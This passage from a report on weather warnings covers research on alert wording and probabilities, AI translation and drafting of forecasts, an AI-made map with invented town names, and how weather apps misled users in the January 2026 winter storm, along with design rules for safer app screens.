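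Sutton (2025) adds two beliefs that affect the last step: that a person can carry out the action, and that it will help. Someone without a car has little reason to believe they can follow "Evacuate immediately". "Walk to higher ground" is easier for most people, but someone in a wheelchair needs a number to call for help or a neighbour who has read the instruction "Wake others".

### Testing the words

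Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, compared three kinds of alert for blackouts, police incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases: incomplete messages of the kind officials currently send, complete messages in the same style, and messages built from the *Warning Lexicon* phrases. People who read the *Lexicon* messages understood and believed them more, and felt more able to act, than either other group. Because these messages did better than the complete ones in the current style, wording and order seem to matter as well as having all five parts. However, Sutton and Olson also wrote the *Lexicon* phrases, and heavy snow was the only weather hazard tested.

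In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues tested which part of an alert an official can drop when space is short. They removed one part at a time from a complete alert about a wildfire or a chemical release. The effect of each omission depended on the hazard, so there is no general rule about which part to cut.

Naming the consequences makes people see a hazard as more serious and more relevant to them, according to *The Warning Lexicon*. But in a New Zealand experiment that Potter and colleagues published in 2018, describing a storm's likely impacts increased people's concern and understanding without making much difference to what they said they would do. People may need to feel threatened before they act, but they also need the message to tell them what to do.

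Nearly all of this research measures what people think of a message, and researchers avoid using it to predict behaviour. People overestimate how readily they would act, and a survey about an imaginary flood can't reproduce cues such as rain on the roof and neighbours loading their cars, or obstacles such as a car that won't start. Although the experiments provide good evidence that one message is clearer than another, they can't reliably show how many more people would leave.

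### Should a warning include a probability?

Officials often worry that percentages will confuse people. The best direct test of this for rapidly changing warnings is *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 489 University of Washington students played through 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. At each update, a student could take shelter, decide not to, or wait. Students lost roughly 300 to 450 points for sheltering and 1,500 if a tornado caught them without shelter, so sheltering was the best choice once the chance of a tornado reached 25%. They earned money for the points they kept.

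Each student saw the risk in only one format. They also moved a slider between "impossible" and "certain" to show how likely they thought a tornado was. When the true chance was between 25% and 40%, they overestimated it by these amounts on average:

| Format | Overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Orange bar | 42 |
| The word "warning" | 34 |
| Orange bar with "25%–40%" | 34 |
| "25%–40%" alone | 25 |
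| An exact percentage | 18 |

Students who saw percentages also trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions. People understood the range "25%–40%" better than the orange bar and the word "warning", even though it covered exactly the same storms, so the extra information in an exact figure isn't the only reason percentages helped. The better decisions are more surprising, because the researchers issued a warning only when sheltering was the best choice, and students could have done as well as possible by sheltering whenever they saw one.

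Colour caused a second misunderstanding. The researchers told everyone that all the storms would have similar winds, but students who saw only colours tended to think a more likely tornado would also be more destructive. Adding percentages to the colours only partly reduced this confusion.

The students were 19 years old on average, most had probably never experienced a tornado, and they risked only points. The result shows that people can cope with changing percentages, but it doesn't show how a family would use them with a tornado approaching.

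Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* and reached a similar conclusion. In nearly all the relevant studies, people understood a forecast better, trusted it more or made better decisions when it included a probability. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, adds the condition that the forecaster must present the probability well.

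That evidence is less independent than 327 studies might suggest. Susan Joslyn, who also worked on the tornado experiment, is an author of at least eight of the fifteen papers the review cites for its central finding that probabilities help. Nothing suggests that her results are wrong, but more teams should repeat them, preferably with people who live where the storms occur.

The review's most useful advice is to put a number beside any word for likelihood, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance)". Words alone are unreliable because people take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is more dangerous. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. People also worry more about a "moderate" risk if it has risen from "low" than if it has fallen from "high", so updates should make clear how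 dangerous the situation is now.

#### Where the advice conflicts

The 2015 alert guide says the best warnings are "specific, consistent, certain, clear and accurate". It's hard to be certain and give a 30% chance in the same message. The writer can mostly resolve this conflict by keeping the uncertainty in the forecast and following it with a separate, definite instruction: "There is a 30% chance that Mill Creek will flood tonight. If you are camping beside it, move uphill before dark."

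Researchers also disagree about whether advice helps. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference paper, reported that people given a recommended decision did no better than people given only a plain forecast, and that adding a recommendation to a probability was no better than giving the probability alone. Warning researchers, however, consider it essential to tell people what protective action to take. Both could be right. A recommendation may add little when people already know their options and what each one costs, as they do in many laboratory games. It may help more when they don't. For example, campers may not know that driving is the most dangerous way out of a valley.

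Results on colour are also mixed. Gulacsik and colleagues cite an earlier wildfire study in which people made better decisions with coloured maps when they were short of time, but with plain text otherwise. Colour may get attention quickly but convey likelihood poorly.

A reasonable policy is to include a probability in outlooks and watches, when people still have time to choose among several precautions. A probability is useful then because households have different thresholds for acting, as the trailer park and the schools did in the cost–loss example. When the water is already rising, an alert's limited characters are better used to tell people where to go. Any probability should come from a forecaster, not straight from an AI ensemble.

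### Warning about weather or about its effects

Forecasters issue a threshold-based warning when they expect the weather to pass a fixed value, such as the 74 mph winds of a US hurricane warning, and an impact-based warning when they expect a certain level of harm.

Thresholds are easy to apply consistently and to check afterwards, since instrument readings show whether the wind reached 74 mph. Their weakness is that the same weather does more damage in some places than in others, which is why Delta's snow thresholds are lower in the Southeast than in the north. A gale is also more dangerous when trees are in full leaf, and an inch of rain matters more if the ground is already soaked.

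The Met Office bases its yellow, amber and red warnings on an event's likelihood and expected impact. Red is the highest level, according to British Red Cross' *UK heatwave June 2026* (2026). England also has separate heat-health alerts, which the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) issues with the Met Office, mainly for health and care services. Until 2023 these alerts used temperature thresholds that varied by region, and they now depend on expected impacts too. According to UKHSA's *What is the impact of climate change and adverse weather on summers* (2026), a red heat-health alert means a risk to life even for healthy people, and possible disruption to transport, energy, water and food.

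Combining likelihood and impact in one colour is convenient for an official deciding how many staff to call in, but it hides information. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is very likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. A commuter might ignore minor disruption, but a hospital should not ignore even a small chance of severe disruption. Whoever writes the warning therefore has to state in the text which risk it describes, so that people can prepare for the right one.

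Impact-based warnings also need more human judgement. An AI weather model can predict 38 °C, but not how many care homes lack cooling or whether railway tracks will buckle, so forecasters need advice from people who know. The warnings are also harder to check, because a successful one can look like a false alarm. If a council closes a road before it floods, the warning may have predicted stranded drivers when nobody gets stranded.

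Forecasters would probably serve the public best by setting the warning level according to expected harm and also publishing the temperature or wind speed behind it. People with unusual needs can then judge their own risk.

### The red heat warning of June 2026

On 24 and 25 June 2026, a red extreme heat warning covered an area from London to Swansea and from Somerset to Birmingham. It warned of impacts including "substantial changes" to working practices and daily routines and a high risk that heat-sensitive equipment would fail, according to Newswav's *Rare red warnings issued as extreme temperatures spark health fears*. On 26 June, the temperature reached a provisional 37.7 °C at Lingwood in Norfolk, the highest on record for June.

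The Met Office surveyed people in the warning area afterwards and found that 96% knew about the warning, and 97% of those said they had done something in response. That would be about 93% of everyone in the area, far more than most warning researchers would expect.

A second survey, published that August, was much less encouraging. United Nations University's *UK Heatwave* (2026) reported that about seven in ten adults in England had come across a heat-health alert, and that 41% of them did nothing to protect themselves. On those figures, only about four in ten adults saw an alert and acted on it. The most common reason for doing nothing was that people didn't think they were at risk.

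The surveys are not directly comparable. The Met Office asked people in the area covered by one exceptional warning about that warning, while the university asked adults across England about a different alert system, possibly before the June heatwave. The surveys may also have counted different things as action. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to quote the 97% alone.

People like to give the sensible answer when they report their own behaviour, and those who ignored the warning may have been less willing to fill in the survey. "Action" can also be as minor as drinking an extra glass of water. A more basic problem is that the survey can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the heat, because hot people open windows and look for shade whether or not anyone has warned them.

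The Met Office could compare ambulance calls, train journeys or park visits just inside the red area with those just outside it, where the weather was almost the same. Any differences might help show whether the red warning itself changed what people did.

The UKHSA's interim estimate is that 2,124 people died in connection with the heat between 21 and 28 June (Health Business, *2,877 excess deaths in May and June heatwaves*, 2026). These deaths show that awareness of a warning is a poor measure of safety. Someone in a top-floor flat that stays hot all night can follow every instruction and still be in danger. The estimate doesn't prove that the warning failed, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

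### Translating warnings with AI

A warning written only in English doesn't help people who can't read English. About 26 million people in the United States have limited English, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The National Weather Service began translating some products with AI in 2021.

The main advantage of AI translation is speed. Yoksoulian (2026), writing for the Illinois News Bureau, describes a study led by Joseph Trujillo-Falcón of the University of Illinois and Monica Bozeman of the weather service. Bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour translating a single product. With LILT software adapted to weather terms, some products now take five to seven minutes, with accuracy scores above 95%. More than 30 offices use the software, and the National Hurricane Center has issued AI-translated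 Spanish advisories since the 2025 season.

A set of translated warnings can score 95% for accuracy even if fewer than 95% of them are safe to send. Trujillo-Falcón (2026) lists the measures used, including BLEU, which scores how many words and short phrases match a human translation, and a similar measure that compares characters. Both give all words roughly equal weight, so if the translation of a 50-word warning says "downhill" instead of "uphill", it still matches on 98% of the words. A better test would give bilingual residents the translated warning and ask them where they would go.

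GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that AI translations were available in five languages but not nationwide, and that the weather service had no plan setting out the project's goals and resource needs. But Trujillo-Falcón reports up to 12 languages across 31 offices. Phone alerts come in English and Spanish, but television and radio alerts are usually only in English.

People also can't count on the translations always being available. In April 2025 they stopped when the contract with LILT lapsed, according to Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025). NOAA said it expected to restore them by 28 April. An agency that stops employing or training bilingual staff because the software works well would have no backup during such a gap.

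Prewritten templates avoid some of these problems. The FCC has produced multilingual versions of common phone alerts, with blanks for the agency, place and time. People can check the translations months before a storm, so checking doesn't delay the alert when the storm arrives. But a template can't include local details such as the loss of the bridge on Pine Road. It makes sense to send the template immediately, then send a translation of the local details once someone has checked it.

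### Drafting forecasts with AI

The Met Office has tested whether AI could write the Shipping Forecast, a short bulletin for 31 sea areas around the British Isles. The bulletin suits such a test because strict rules govern its vocabulary and length, and there is a large archive of human examples. *The promising potential of vision language models for the generation of textual weather forecasts* (Steele, Dale and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In one, a language model received a written summary of the weather data. In the other, the team turned 24 hours of data into a video one or two seconds long and trained a model to write the forecast from it.

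The team compared each draft word by word with what a forecaster had written. Its score combined precision, the share of the model's words that matched, with recall, the share of the forecaster's words that the model included:

| Element | From written data | From video |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | 75% | 59% |
| Visibility | 75% | 64% |
| Wind | 57% | 40% |
| Weather | 42% | 44% |
| Average | 62% | 52% |

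A sentence can be accurate without matching the forecaster's exact words, so a score of 62% doesn't mean that 38% of the forecast was wrong. The type of error is more informative than the score. For sea state, 89% of the words in the video model's drafts matched the forecasters' text, but the drafts contained only 44% of the words in that text. The model was usually right in what it wrote, but it left out more than half of what it should have included. Omissions in a warning are harder to catch than mistakes, because the reviewer sees a fluent sentence with no visible error.

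The test covered only one winter. The team also split the bulletins at random, so the model may have trained on a forecast from a few hours before or after the one it was tested on. That probably raised the scores. But the test used 2025 versions of Amazon's Nova models, and newer models might do considerably better.

Matching a forecaster's words is also the wrong final goal, because the forecaster can be wrong. The Met Office's *Smarter forecasts, safer seas* explains that the agency normally checks the Shipping Forecast against observations and a detailed analysis of past conditions. The agency told Ship Technology that a separate prototype that drafts the text automatically did as well as human forecasters. Even so, the Met Office says it has no current plans to use AI to produce the live bulletin. It sees AI as a way to write first drafts of some of its nearly 300 text products.

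The public may need persuading to trust AI forecasts. In another Met Office survey, around 80% of people said they would be confident making decisions from physics-based forecasts, compared with around 40% for forecasts made with AI. About a fifth said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, which is reasonable given that they had never knowingly used one. Agencies should be open about using AI, but they should explain it outside emergency alerts. An alert's source line should name the body responsible for the warning.

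### The towns that didn't exist

On 3 January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and weaker gusts at "Whata Bod", but neither place exists. In *‘Whata Bod’*, Mellen reported that the agency confirmed the office had used generative AI to make the base map. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* records the same date and invented names.

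The post stayed up until Monday, when The Washington Post asked about it, although the agency said the office corrected the map quickly. The replacement also looked AI-generated but had fewer errors, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*. A November post from the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had the logo of Google's Gemini and misspelled place names, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

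The forecast was for mild weather, and nobody reported any harm, but the error matters because people use place names to decide whether a warning applies to them. It was also easy to avoid, since weather offices already have accurate maps and ordinary software can put the right names on them every time. The agency doesn't prohibit staff from using AI for public material, so the only safeguard was somebody noticing the error, which anyone who knew the area would have done within seconds.

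### Checks before release

A person who reviews an AI-drafted or AI-translated warning should check for the errors that such tools actually make. Spelling and grammar are usually fine. A short list could be:

1. Look for missing parts first. Find the source, hazard, consequences, location, time and action before reading for style.
2. Compare every place, number and time with the official warning. Find each place on a map that the AI did not make.
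3. Read the instruction by itself. Make sure it suits this hazard and that people can do it at this hour. Pay particular attention to "not", "up" and "down".
4. Replace acronyms, idioms and technical terms.
5. Ask where any probability came from. If a forecaster didn't supply it, take it out.
6. Compare the colour, headline and advice with other warnings already in force. If they disagree, call the office that issued the other warning.
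7. Have a fluent reader check at least the place, time and action in each translation. If nobody is available, send an approved template.
8. Preview the alert exactly as phones will show it, including the 90-character version, and confirm that the map area is attached. Los Angeles County's false alert in January 2025 went wrong after an official had approved it.

Each check takes time that people could spend getting to safety. Kerrville had 26 minutes' notice in July 2025, so a five-minute review would have taken almost a fifth of it. The office should set a time limit in advance, perhaps two minutes for a flash flood, after which the duty officer sends the prewritten version.

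Doing most of the reviewing before the storm would be better still. An AI system could draft and translate hundreds of local templates in quiet weather, and forecasters, emergency managers and residents could spend weeks correcting them. When a storm came, the duty officer would only have to choose a template and check the place and time, which software can copy from the official warning.

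## Weather apps in dangerous storms: over-trust and safer design

However carefully an agency words a warning, many people will read it in an app that also shows a separate forecast. The winter storm of 23–27 January 2026 gave Americans most of a week to compare the two. More than 240 million people in over 40 states lay in its path, according to ForecastWatch's *Major U.S. Snowstorm Forecast Accuracy Analysis January 23-26* (2026). Days ahead, some apps showed far more snow than fell:

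| City | Apps showed | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Over 20 inches of snow | 6.9 inches of snow and sleet |
| Raleigh | About 12 inches of snow | 0.6 inches of snow and sleet, 0.28 inches of ice |
| Nashville | Up to 18 inches of snow | 1.4 inches of snow, 0.42 inches of ice |

The Washington figures come from *Why the winter storm in D.C. on Sunday was so exceptional* (Samenow, Halverson and Livingston, 2026), and the Raleigh figures from *Why Raleigh dodged the worst of the winter storm* (Axios, 2026). In *According to Apple’s Weather app, those of us in Nashville can expect*, Sellers (2026) attributes the Nashville forecast to Apple Weather, the app that comes with the iPhone. The local weather service office was giving Sellers's area a 37% chance of more than six inches. *Preliminary Local Storm Report* (National Weather Service, 2026) recorded the 1.4 inches of snow,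 and *Nashville ice storm* (Axios, 2026) reported the ice.

The Nashville total was about thirteen times too high, but the more serious error was predicting snow when the main hazard was ice. Ice brought down trees and 109 utility poles, and 230,000 customers of the city's electric company lost power. The company took 16 days to reconnect everyone, and Tennessee reported 29 deaths from the weather, according to the public radio station WPLN. A household that trusted the app would have prepared to be snowed in for a few days rather than to go two weeks without power.

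The apps' snow totals also fell as the storm approached, and MacRumors' *Apple Weather and Snow* (2026) reported lower figures in many cities by 22 January. In the models' forecasts for South Carolina, the heavy snow shifted north during the week, but the threat of damaging ice remained, according to the South Carolina State Climatology Office's *January 24-25, 2026 Winter Storm* (2026). Someone following only the snow total could have decided that the danger was passing. An app can therefore give false reassurance while an official alert is active, even when its first forecast was too alarming.

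### How an app arrives at twenty inches

Most commentators blamed apps that show a single run of a single model. 9to5Mac's *Apple Weather is probably wrong about how much snow* quotes a New York Times report that many apps do this, while meteorologists draw on many models. The choice of model mattered a great deal early that week. The main American model, the GFS, forecast a southern track with freezing rain on the Gulf Coast, while the European model forecast a track further north, according to Cult of Mac's *Snowmageddon?* (2026). The models did not begin to agree until the Wednesday, four days before the storm reached Washington, whereas Apple Weather shows snow totals up to ten days ahead.

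The models that commentators blamed for the January totals were mostly the older, physics-based kind, so the totals are not good evidence against AI forecasting. Apple says it uses data from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and others, but the list doesn't identify the model behind the 18-inch forecast for Nashville. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the weather service was using its new AI models during the storm. The service's forecasters could compare those models with everything else before they published a number.

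The type of precipitation was the hardest thing to forecast. Putman, Partyka and Erdman (2026) explain in *GMAO's GEOS Model Performs Well With Back-to-Back Winter Storms* that it depended on a layer of warm air two to three kilometres up. Without that layer, snow reached the ground as snow. Where the layer was thin, snowflakes partly melted as they fell through it and refroze into small pellets of ice, called sleet. Where it was thick, they melted completely, fell as rain and froze on the roads, branches and power lines they hit. The air near the ground was below freezing in all three cases, so people could not tell from the temperature in an app which type to expect. A model that makes the warm layer slightly too cold can forecast a blizzard instead of an ice storm.

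The same amount of water also produces very different depths of snow and sleet. The University of Maryland's *Last Night's Snow Forecast* gives the common rule that one inch of water makes ten inches of snow, though slight warmth can lower the ratio. At ten to one, the 1.99 inches of water in the frozen mixture that fell on Washington would have made 19.9 inches of snow, close to what the apps were showing. Sleet is much denser. Samenow and colleagues equate 2–4 inches of it with 7–14 inches of snow, which implies only about three inches of sleet per inch of water. An app could therefore have forecast the amount of water correctly and still been wrong about the depth by 13 inches.

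Those apps were more accurate than they seemed about the weight of what would fall, because two inches of water, once frozen, weigh the same whether they lie seven inches deep or twenty. Samenow and colleagues also expected this storm to disrupt the city for longer than ordinary snow would.

Interpolating to a postcode adds another error near the boundary between snow and ice. Suppose one grid point has 12 inches of snow and no ice, and the next has half an inch of ice and no snow. The interpolated forecast for a town halfway between them is 6 inches of snow and a quarter of an inch of ice, a mix the model did not forecast at either point. The real boundary can be narrow. ForecastWatch notes that 20 miles can separate bare ground from 8 inches of snow, about the distance between neighbouring points on a 31 km grid. Regional models use finer grids, but a forecast for a postcode looks equally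 precise whichever grid it came from.

### Ten forecasts and one number

In this made-up example, an ensemble has ten runs for one town, four days before a storm:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (inches) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| Ice (inches) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An app that shows only run 10 predicts 20 inches of snow. One that averages all ten runs predicts 6 inches (60 / 10), which sounds routine and matches only one run. One that uses the median, the middle of the ordered list, predicts 3.5 inches. None of these snow totals shows that half the runs forecast at least a quarter of an inch of ice, an amount that Axios says can be catastrophic.

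An app that shows one run can also change its forecast sharply when nothing important has changed. If each update showed one of these ten runs at random, the snow total would have a 28% chance of changing by ten inches or more between updates. Successive runs of a real model are more alike than runs picked at random, so the jumps are usually smaller.

A better summary would drop the lowest and highest snow totals and give the range of the other eight, which is 1 to 14 inches, with a 50% chance of damaging ice. This is less satisfying than "20 inches" but more useful, because a resident learns that the snow total is uncertain and that the power may well fail.

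### Forecasters had trouble too

Human forecasters struggled with the same warm layer. The weather service and television meteorologists expected more freezing rain than sleet around Raleigh, but the reverse happened. Samenow and colleagues, who forecast for The Washington Post, admit overplaying the snow on the Wednesday and later the risk of power cuts. Their map on the Thursday predicted 5 to 10 inches for the centre of the region, which was about right. This is their own assessment, but they had published the map three days before the storm.

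ForecastWatch, which sells data on forecast accuracy, compared snow maps that seven providers published on 22 January. Most put the heaviest snow too far south, and nearly all predicted too much for Kentucky. Most of Kentucky got less than 5 inches, but OpenSnow showed two feet or more across much of the state, The Weather Channel showed 18 inches or more across the northern half, and AccuWeather showed 6 to 12 inches across most of the state. The weather service also predicted too much snow for Kentucky, and too little for New England.

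The Weather Channel's map was less wrong than it seems near Kentucky's northern border. The National Weather Service (2026) recorded 6 to 13 inches of snow and sleet across northern Kentucky and southern Indiana. The comparison also used national maps, not the totals that apps gave for particular addresses, so it can't show whether apps with meteorologists do better than apps without them.

A single model run is sometimes right when most forecasters doubt it. Before the blizzard that hit New York in February 2026, only the GFS predicted a massive storm, while newer AI models gave less certain forecasts. Because the GFS had a mixed record, many forecasters waited until two days before the storm to say that parts of New York might get more than a foot of snow, according to Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026). "There's no perfect model yet," said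 Bob Oravec of the US Weather Prediction Center, quoted by Carrier Management (2026). An app that showed the raw GFS forecast would have warned its users earlier, but they couldn't have known in advance that the forecast was right.

### The app makers' case

James Belanger, a vice president of The Weather Company, argued in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) that "not all weather apps are created equal". The company's Weather Channel app uses more than 100 weather models, including its own, along with weather service data and input from over 100,000 members of the public. AI combines these sources by learning which models are most accurate in which conditions. Belanger says people still make the final decision on every forecast the app shows, with help from the company's more than 100 meteorologists.

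The argument for blending models is sound. Weighted combinations of models have matched or beaten individual models for decades, and a blend is much less likely than a single run to show an extreme total. Apps are also quick to read and already on people's phones. Even their critics think they work well on an ordinary summer day.

But "final say" probably means less than it seems to. The United States has roughly 41,000 postcodes. If a quarter of the company's 100 or so meteorologists are working at any time, each has more than 1,600 postcodes to watch, besides any other duties, so they are supervising the system rather than checking each forecast. The company could strengthen its case by publishing how often its staff overrule the blend in dangerous weather and whether their changes help.

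EverythingWeather, a smaller app built by National Weather Service meteorologist Cory Mottice, displays the agency's own forecasts, which meteorologists at more than 125 local offices have already checked and adjusted. The app has no second forecast that could contradict an official warning, but users still see any errors in the agency's forecasts.

### Who is criticising the apps

Several critics sell human forecasts or work for organisations that produce them. Steven DiMartino, who told the Associated Press that apps provide data without explanation, runs a paid subscription service with the slogan "Meteorology Not Modelology". Mottice's employer and app both rely on weather service forecasts, although Mottice calls the app "just for fun". Marc Weinberg, who wrote that at least 95% of meteorologists would be happy if Apple Weather disappeared, forecasts for a television station in Kentucky.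 People have been shifting from television to phones for forecasts since 2006, according to the American Meteorological Society's *Highlights from the CoFU2 Study*.

The criticism may still be right despite these interests, and university meteorologists raised similar objections in the same report. Victor Gensini of Northern Illinois University said many apps "oversimplify uncertainty" and show precise numbers that imply too much confidence.

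A bigger problem is that much of the evidence against apps in January came from screenshots and users' own accounts, and people are more likely to share an app that shows 30 inches than one that shows 5. The examples prove that some apps displayed badly misleading totals, but not how often this happens or how the same apps compare with the official forecast over a whole winter.

### How people use their apps

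In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 53% of Americans said they got weather forecasts from apps and 43% said television. Among app users in YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), 33% called the forecasts very accurate and 58% somewhat accurate. Television viewers rated television forecasts about the same. People therefore seem to trust an app's forecast roughly as much as a human presenter's, whether or not a meteorologist has checked it.

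People may not look at a weather app for long. Phan (2017) surveyed 308 students at three universities in the south-eastern United States. Apps were their main source of forecasts, but they spent very little time in them and tended to look for short-term information such as the hourly forecast. Older people may behave differently, but anyone who looks for only a few seconds will mostly see an icon, a temperature and a percentage.

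During January's storm, the day began around Washington with moderate to heavy snow, followed by ten to twelve hours of sleet. An app with one icon for the day can show only one of these, and a user who sees a snowflake may not scroll down to the sleet forecast.

Percentages confuse people in a different way. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like this one. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the interpretation that it would rain 30% of the time tomorrow. Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols later found that people made fewer mistakes like this when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. Even someone who understands the percentage can't tell from it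 how bad the weather will be. A 20% chance of freezing rain may mean a week without power, even though a 90% chance of snow may mean only a dusting.

Experiments suggest that apps shouldn't hide real changes in a forecast to look steady. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to close schools based on successive snow forecasts. Changes in the forecasts reduced people's trust, but errors reduced it more. An app that keeps showing an outdated forecast of 18 inches of snow to avoid a sudden change is likely to lose more trust in the end.

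In other experiments, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People generally relied more on the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In the research on algorithm aversion, which seems to show the opposite, participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may therefore trust an automated forecast readily until they see it make mistakes.

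None of these studies observed people choosing between their app and an official warning during a real storm. Automation bias makes over-trust plausible, but the surveys can't show how many people would stay on the road because an app showed light snow.

### Distrusting AI by name

People seem far more sceptical when a survey asks about AI directly. In a Met Office survey of more than 6,000 UK adults, about 80% were confident making decisions based on physics-based forecasts, but only about 40% were confident using AI ones. The gap appeared for both everyday plans and important events. In the same survey, 78% rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, while 45% expected AI forecasts to be, according to *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*.

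Part of the gap in expected accuracy comes from the fifth of people who didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be. Fewer than 1% said this about physics-based forecasts, the Met Office reported. Counting only those who gave an opinion, about 56% (45 / 80) expected AI forecasts to be accurate, and the gap narrows from 33 percentage points to about 22, which is still large. Edward Pope, who led the research, sees "rational scepticism" in the results.

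Yet the people surveyed had probably been relying on some AI for years. The Met Office says it has long used machine learning in its forecasting, although it doesn't publish forecasts made only by AI models. In the United States, the popular Weather Channel app uses AI to combine its sources. Someone can say in a survey that they distrust AI and still use the app that came with their phone without noticing any contradiction, because the app usually doesn't mention AI and they never have to decide whether to trust it.

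Most people also judge an app by how it does on ordinary days. Suppose an app is right on 342 of 360 ordinary days and on two of the five days with dangerous weather. It is right 94% of the time overall, so its user has little reason to suspect that it is wrong on most dangerous days.

The British survey and the American polls questioned different people, so they can't prove that the same individuals hold both attitudes. Still, they give good reason not to rely on an "AI" label as a safeguard. The label could put people off a forecast when the AI is the most accurate source available, and many official forecasts would need it too. Users would learn more from being told whether a forecaster had checked the figure and how accurate similar figures had been in past storms.

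### Rules for a safer screen

The five rules below follow from the faults that appeared in January. They are based mostly on reasoning, so companies should also test them by showing different users different versions of a screen and asking what they would do next.

#### Official warnings first and unaltered

An app should put official warnings at the top of the screen, because a person who only glances at it may read nothing else. On 25 January, ice storm warnings ran from central Texas to the western Carolinas, according to the Weather Prediction Center's *Storm Summary Number 4 for Major January Winter Storm* (2026). Anyone who saw "Ice Storm Warning" above a large snow total would at least have known that snow was not the only danger.

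An app company that rewrites an official warning could drop the name of a road or the word "not", and neighbours with different apps would then have different instructions. The best argument for rewriting is that many official messages are badly written, and a company could sometimes write a clearer one. The company can instead leave the warning unaltered and add its own explanation below it, under its own name.

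A warning may last for two days, and people stop noticing a banner they have seen many times. The app could shrink the banner to a single line once the user has opened it, then expand it again whenever the agency changes the warning.

#### The issuer and the time

The National Weather Service's *Baltimore and Washington DC Enhanced Metro Forecast/Outlook* (2026), issued on the morning of the storm, is a good example to copy. It starts with the issuing office and the time, 6:59 a.m. The winter storm warning comes next, followed by a forecast of 4 to 6 inches of snow and sleet that day and, separately, up to a tenth of an inch of ice.

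An app needs to show the source and time of both the official warning and its own prediction, because they differ. The line under the warning could read "National Weather Service, 6:59 a.m.", and the line under the hourly figures could read "Computer estimate from 1 a.m. data, not checked by a forecaster". Users could then see that the milder forecast is six hours older than the warning. Companies may not want to print "not checked by a forecaster", so regulators or app stores have good reason to require it.

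#### Ranges instead of single totals

An app should show a range for snow and give ice its own line, as in "1 to 14 inches of snow, 50% chance of damaging ice". Its developers also need to check, using past storms, that its ranges are well calibrated.

Four days before the storm, a narrow range would be false precision, but users may find a range of 1 to 14 inches useless, and a company that shows it may lose them to a rival that confidently predicts 9. When the range is too wide to help, the app can leave out the total and describe the possibilities in words. Samenow and colleagues did something similar in January. They mentioned a possible storm a week ahead, described several scenarios on the Tuesday, and published their map of likely totals on the Thursday.

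#### A fixed rule for conflicts

A company should decide before the storm season what to show when its prediction differs from the official one, and publish that rule. In the middle of a storm it has a commercial reason to prefer the more dramatic number, since traffic rises when people are worried. A workable rule could be:

| Situation | What the main screen shows |
|---|---|
| An official warning is active and the app's prediction is milder | The official forecast, with the app's figures one tap away |
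| An official warning is active and the app's prediction is more severe | The official forecast, plus the chance of something worse |
| The official warning is for ice and the app predicts snow | The official hazard and amounts |
| No official warning is active and the app predicts dangerous weather | A range and a probability, with "No official warning as of 4:10 p.m." |

The rule treats milder predictions more strictly because they can do more harm. A driver who trusts a mild forecast that turns out to be wrong may be on a bridge when it freezes, while someone who mistakenly trusts a severe one usually loses only time and money. Those losses still matter, so the app should present a more severe prediction as a possibility, not as the main forecast. Corey Davis, North Carolina's assistant state climatologist, understood why people who had bought a generator might see the Raleigh forecast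 as a failure.

The official forecast will sometimes be the worse one. In Raleigh, this rule would have replaced a forecast of a foot of snow with one of mostly freezing rain. That forecast was also wrong, but by less, and people who prepared for ice would have been ready for the quarter of an inch that fell. In the February blizzard, an app following the rule could have mentioned the chance of a much bigger storm before most forecasters did.

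Averaging the two forecasts would be worse than choosing either. If the official forecast is 2 inches of snow with damaging ice and the app's is 18 inches of snow, the average is 10 inches of snow and half as much ice. Neither source forecast that combination, and it understates the main danger.

#### A visible notice when the alert feed fails

If an app loses its connection to the official alerts, it usually leaves the space for warnings empty, which looks the same as a day with no warnings. The app should distinguish between "No warnings, checked at 4:10 p.m." and "Can't check for warnings. Last checked at 2:30 p.m."

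Failures like this are most likely when people most need the warning, because ice that brings down power lines also cuts off home internet and can disable mobile masts. The loud emergency alerts sent to phones by cell broadcast won't always help, because the US weather service uses them for tornadoes and the most dangerous flash floods but not for ice storm warnings.

The app has to track both when the company's server last read the agency's feed and when the phone last reached the server, because either connection can fail. The phone must be able to produce the notice itself, since the server can't send anything to an offline phone. It should also keep showing the last warning it received, marked as possibly out of date, until the expiry time in the message.

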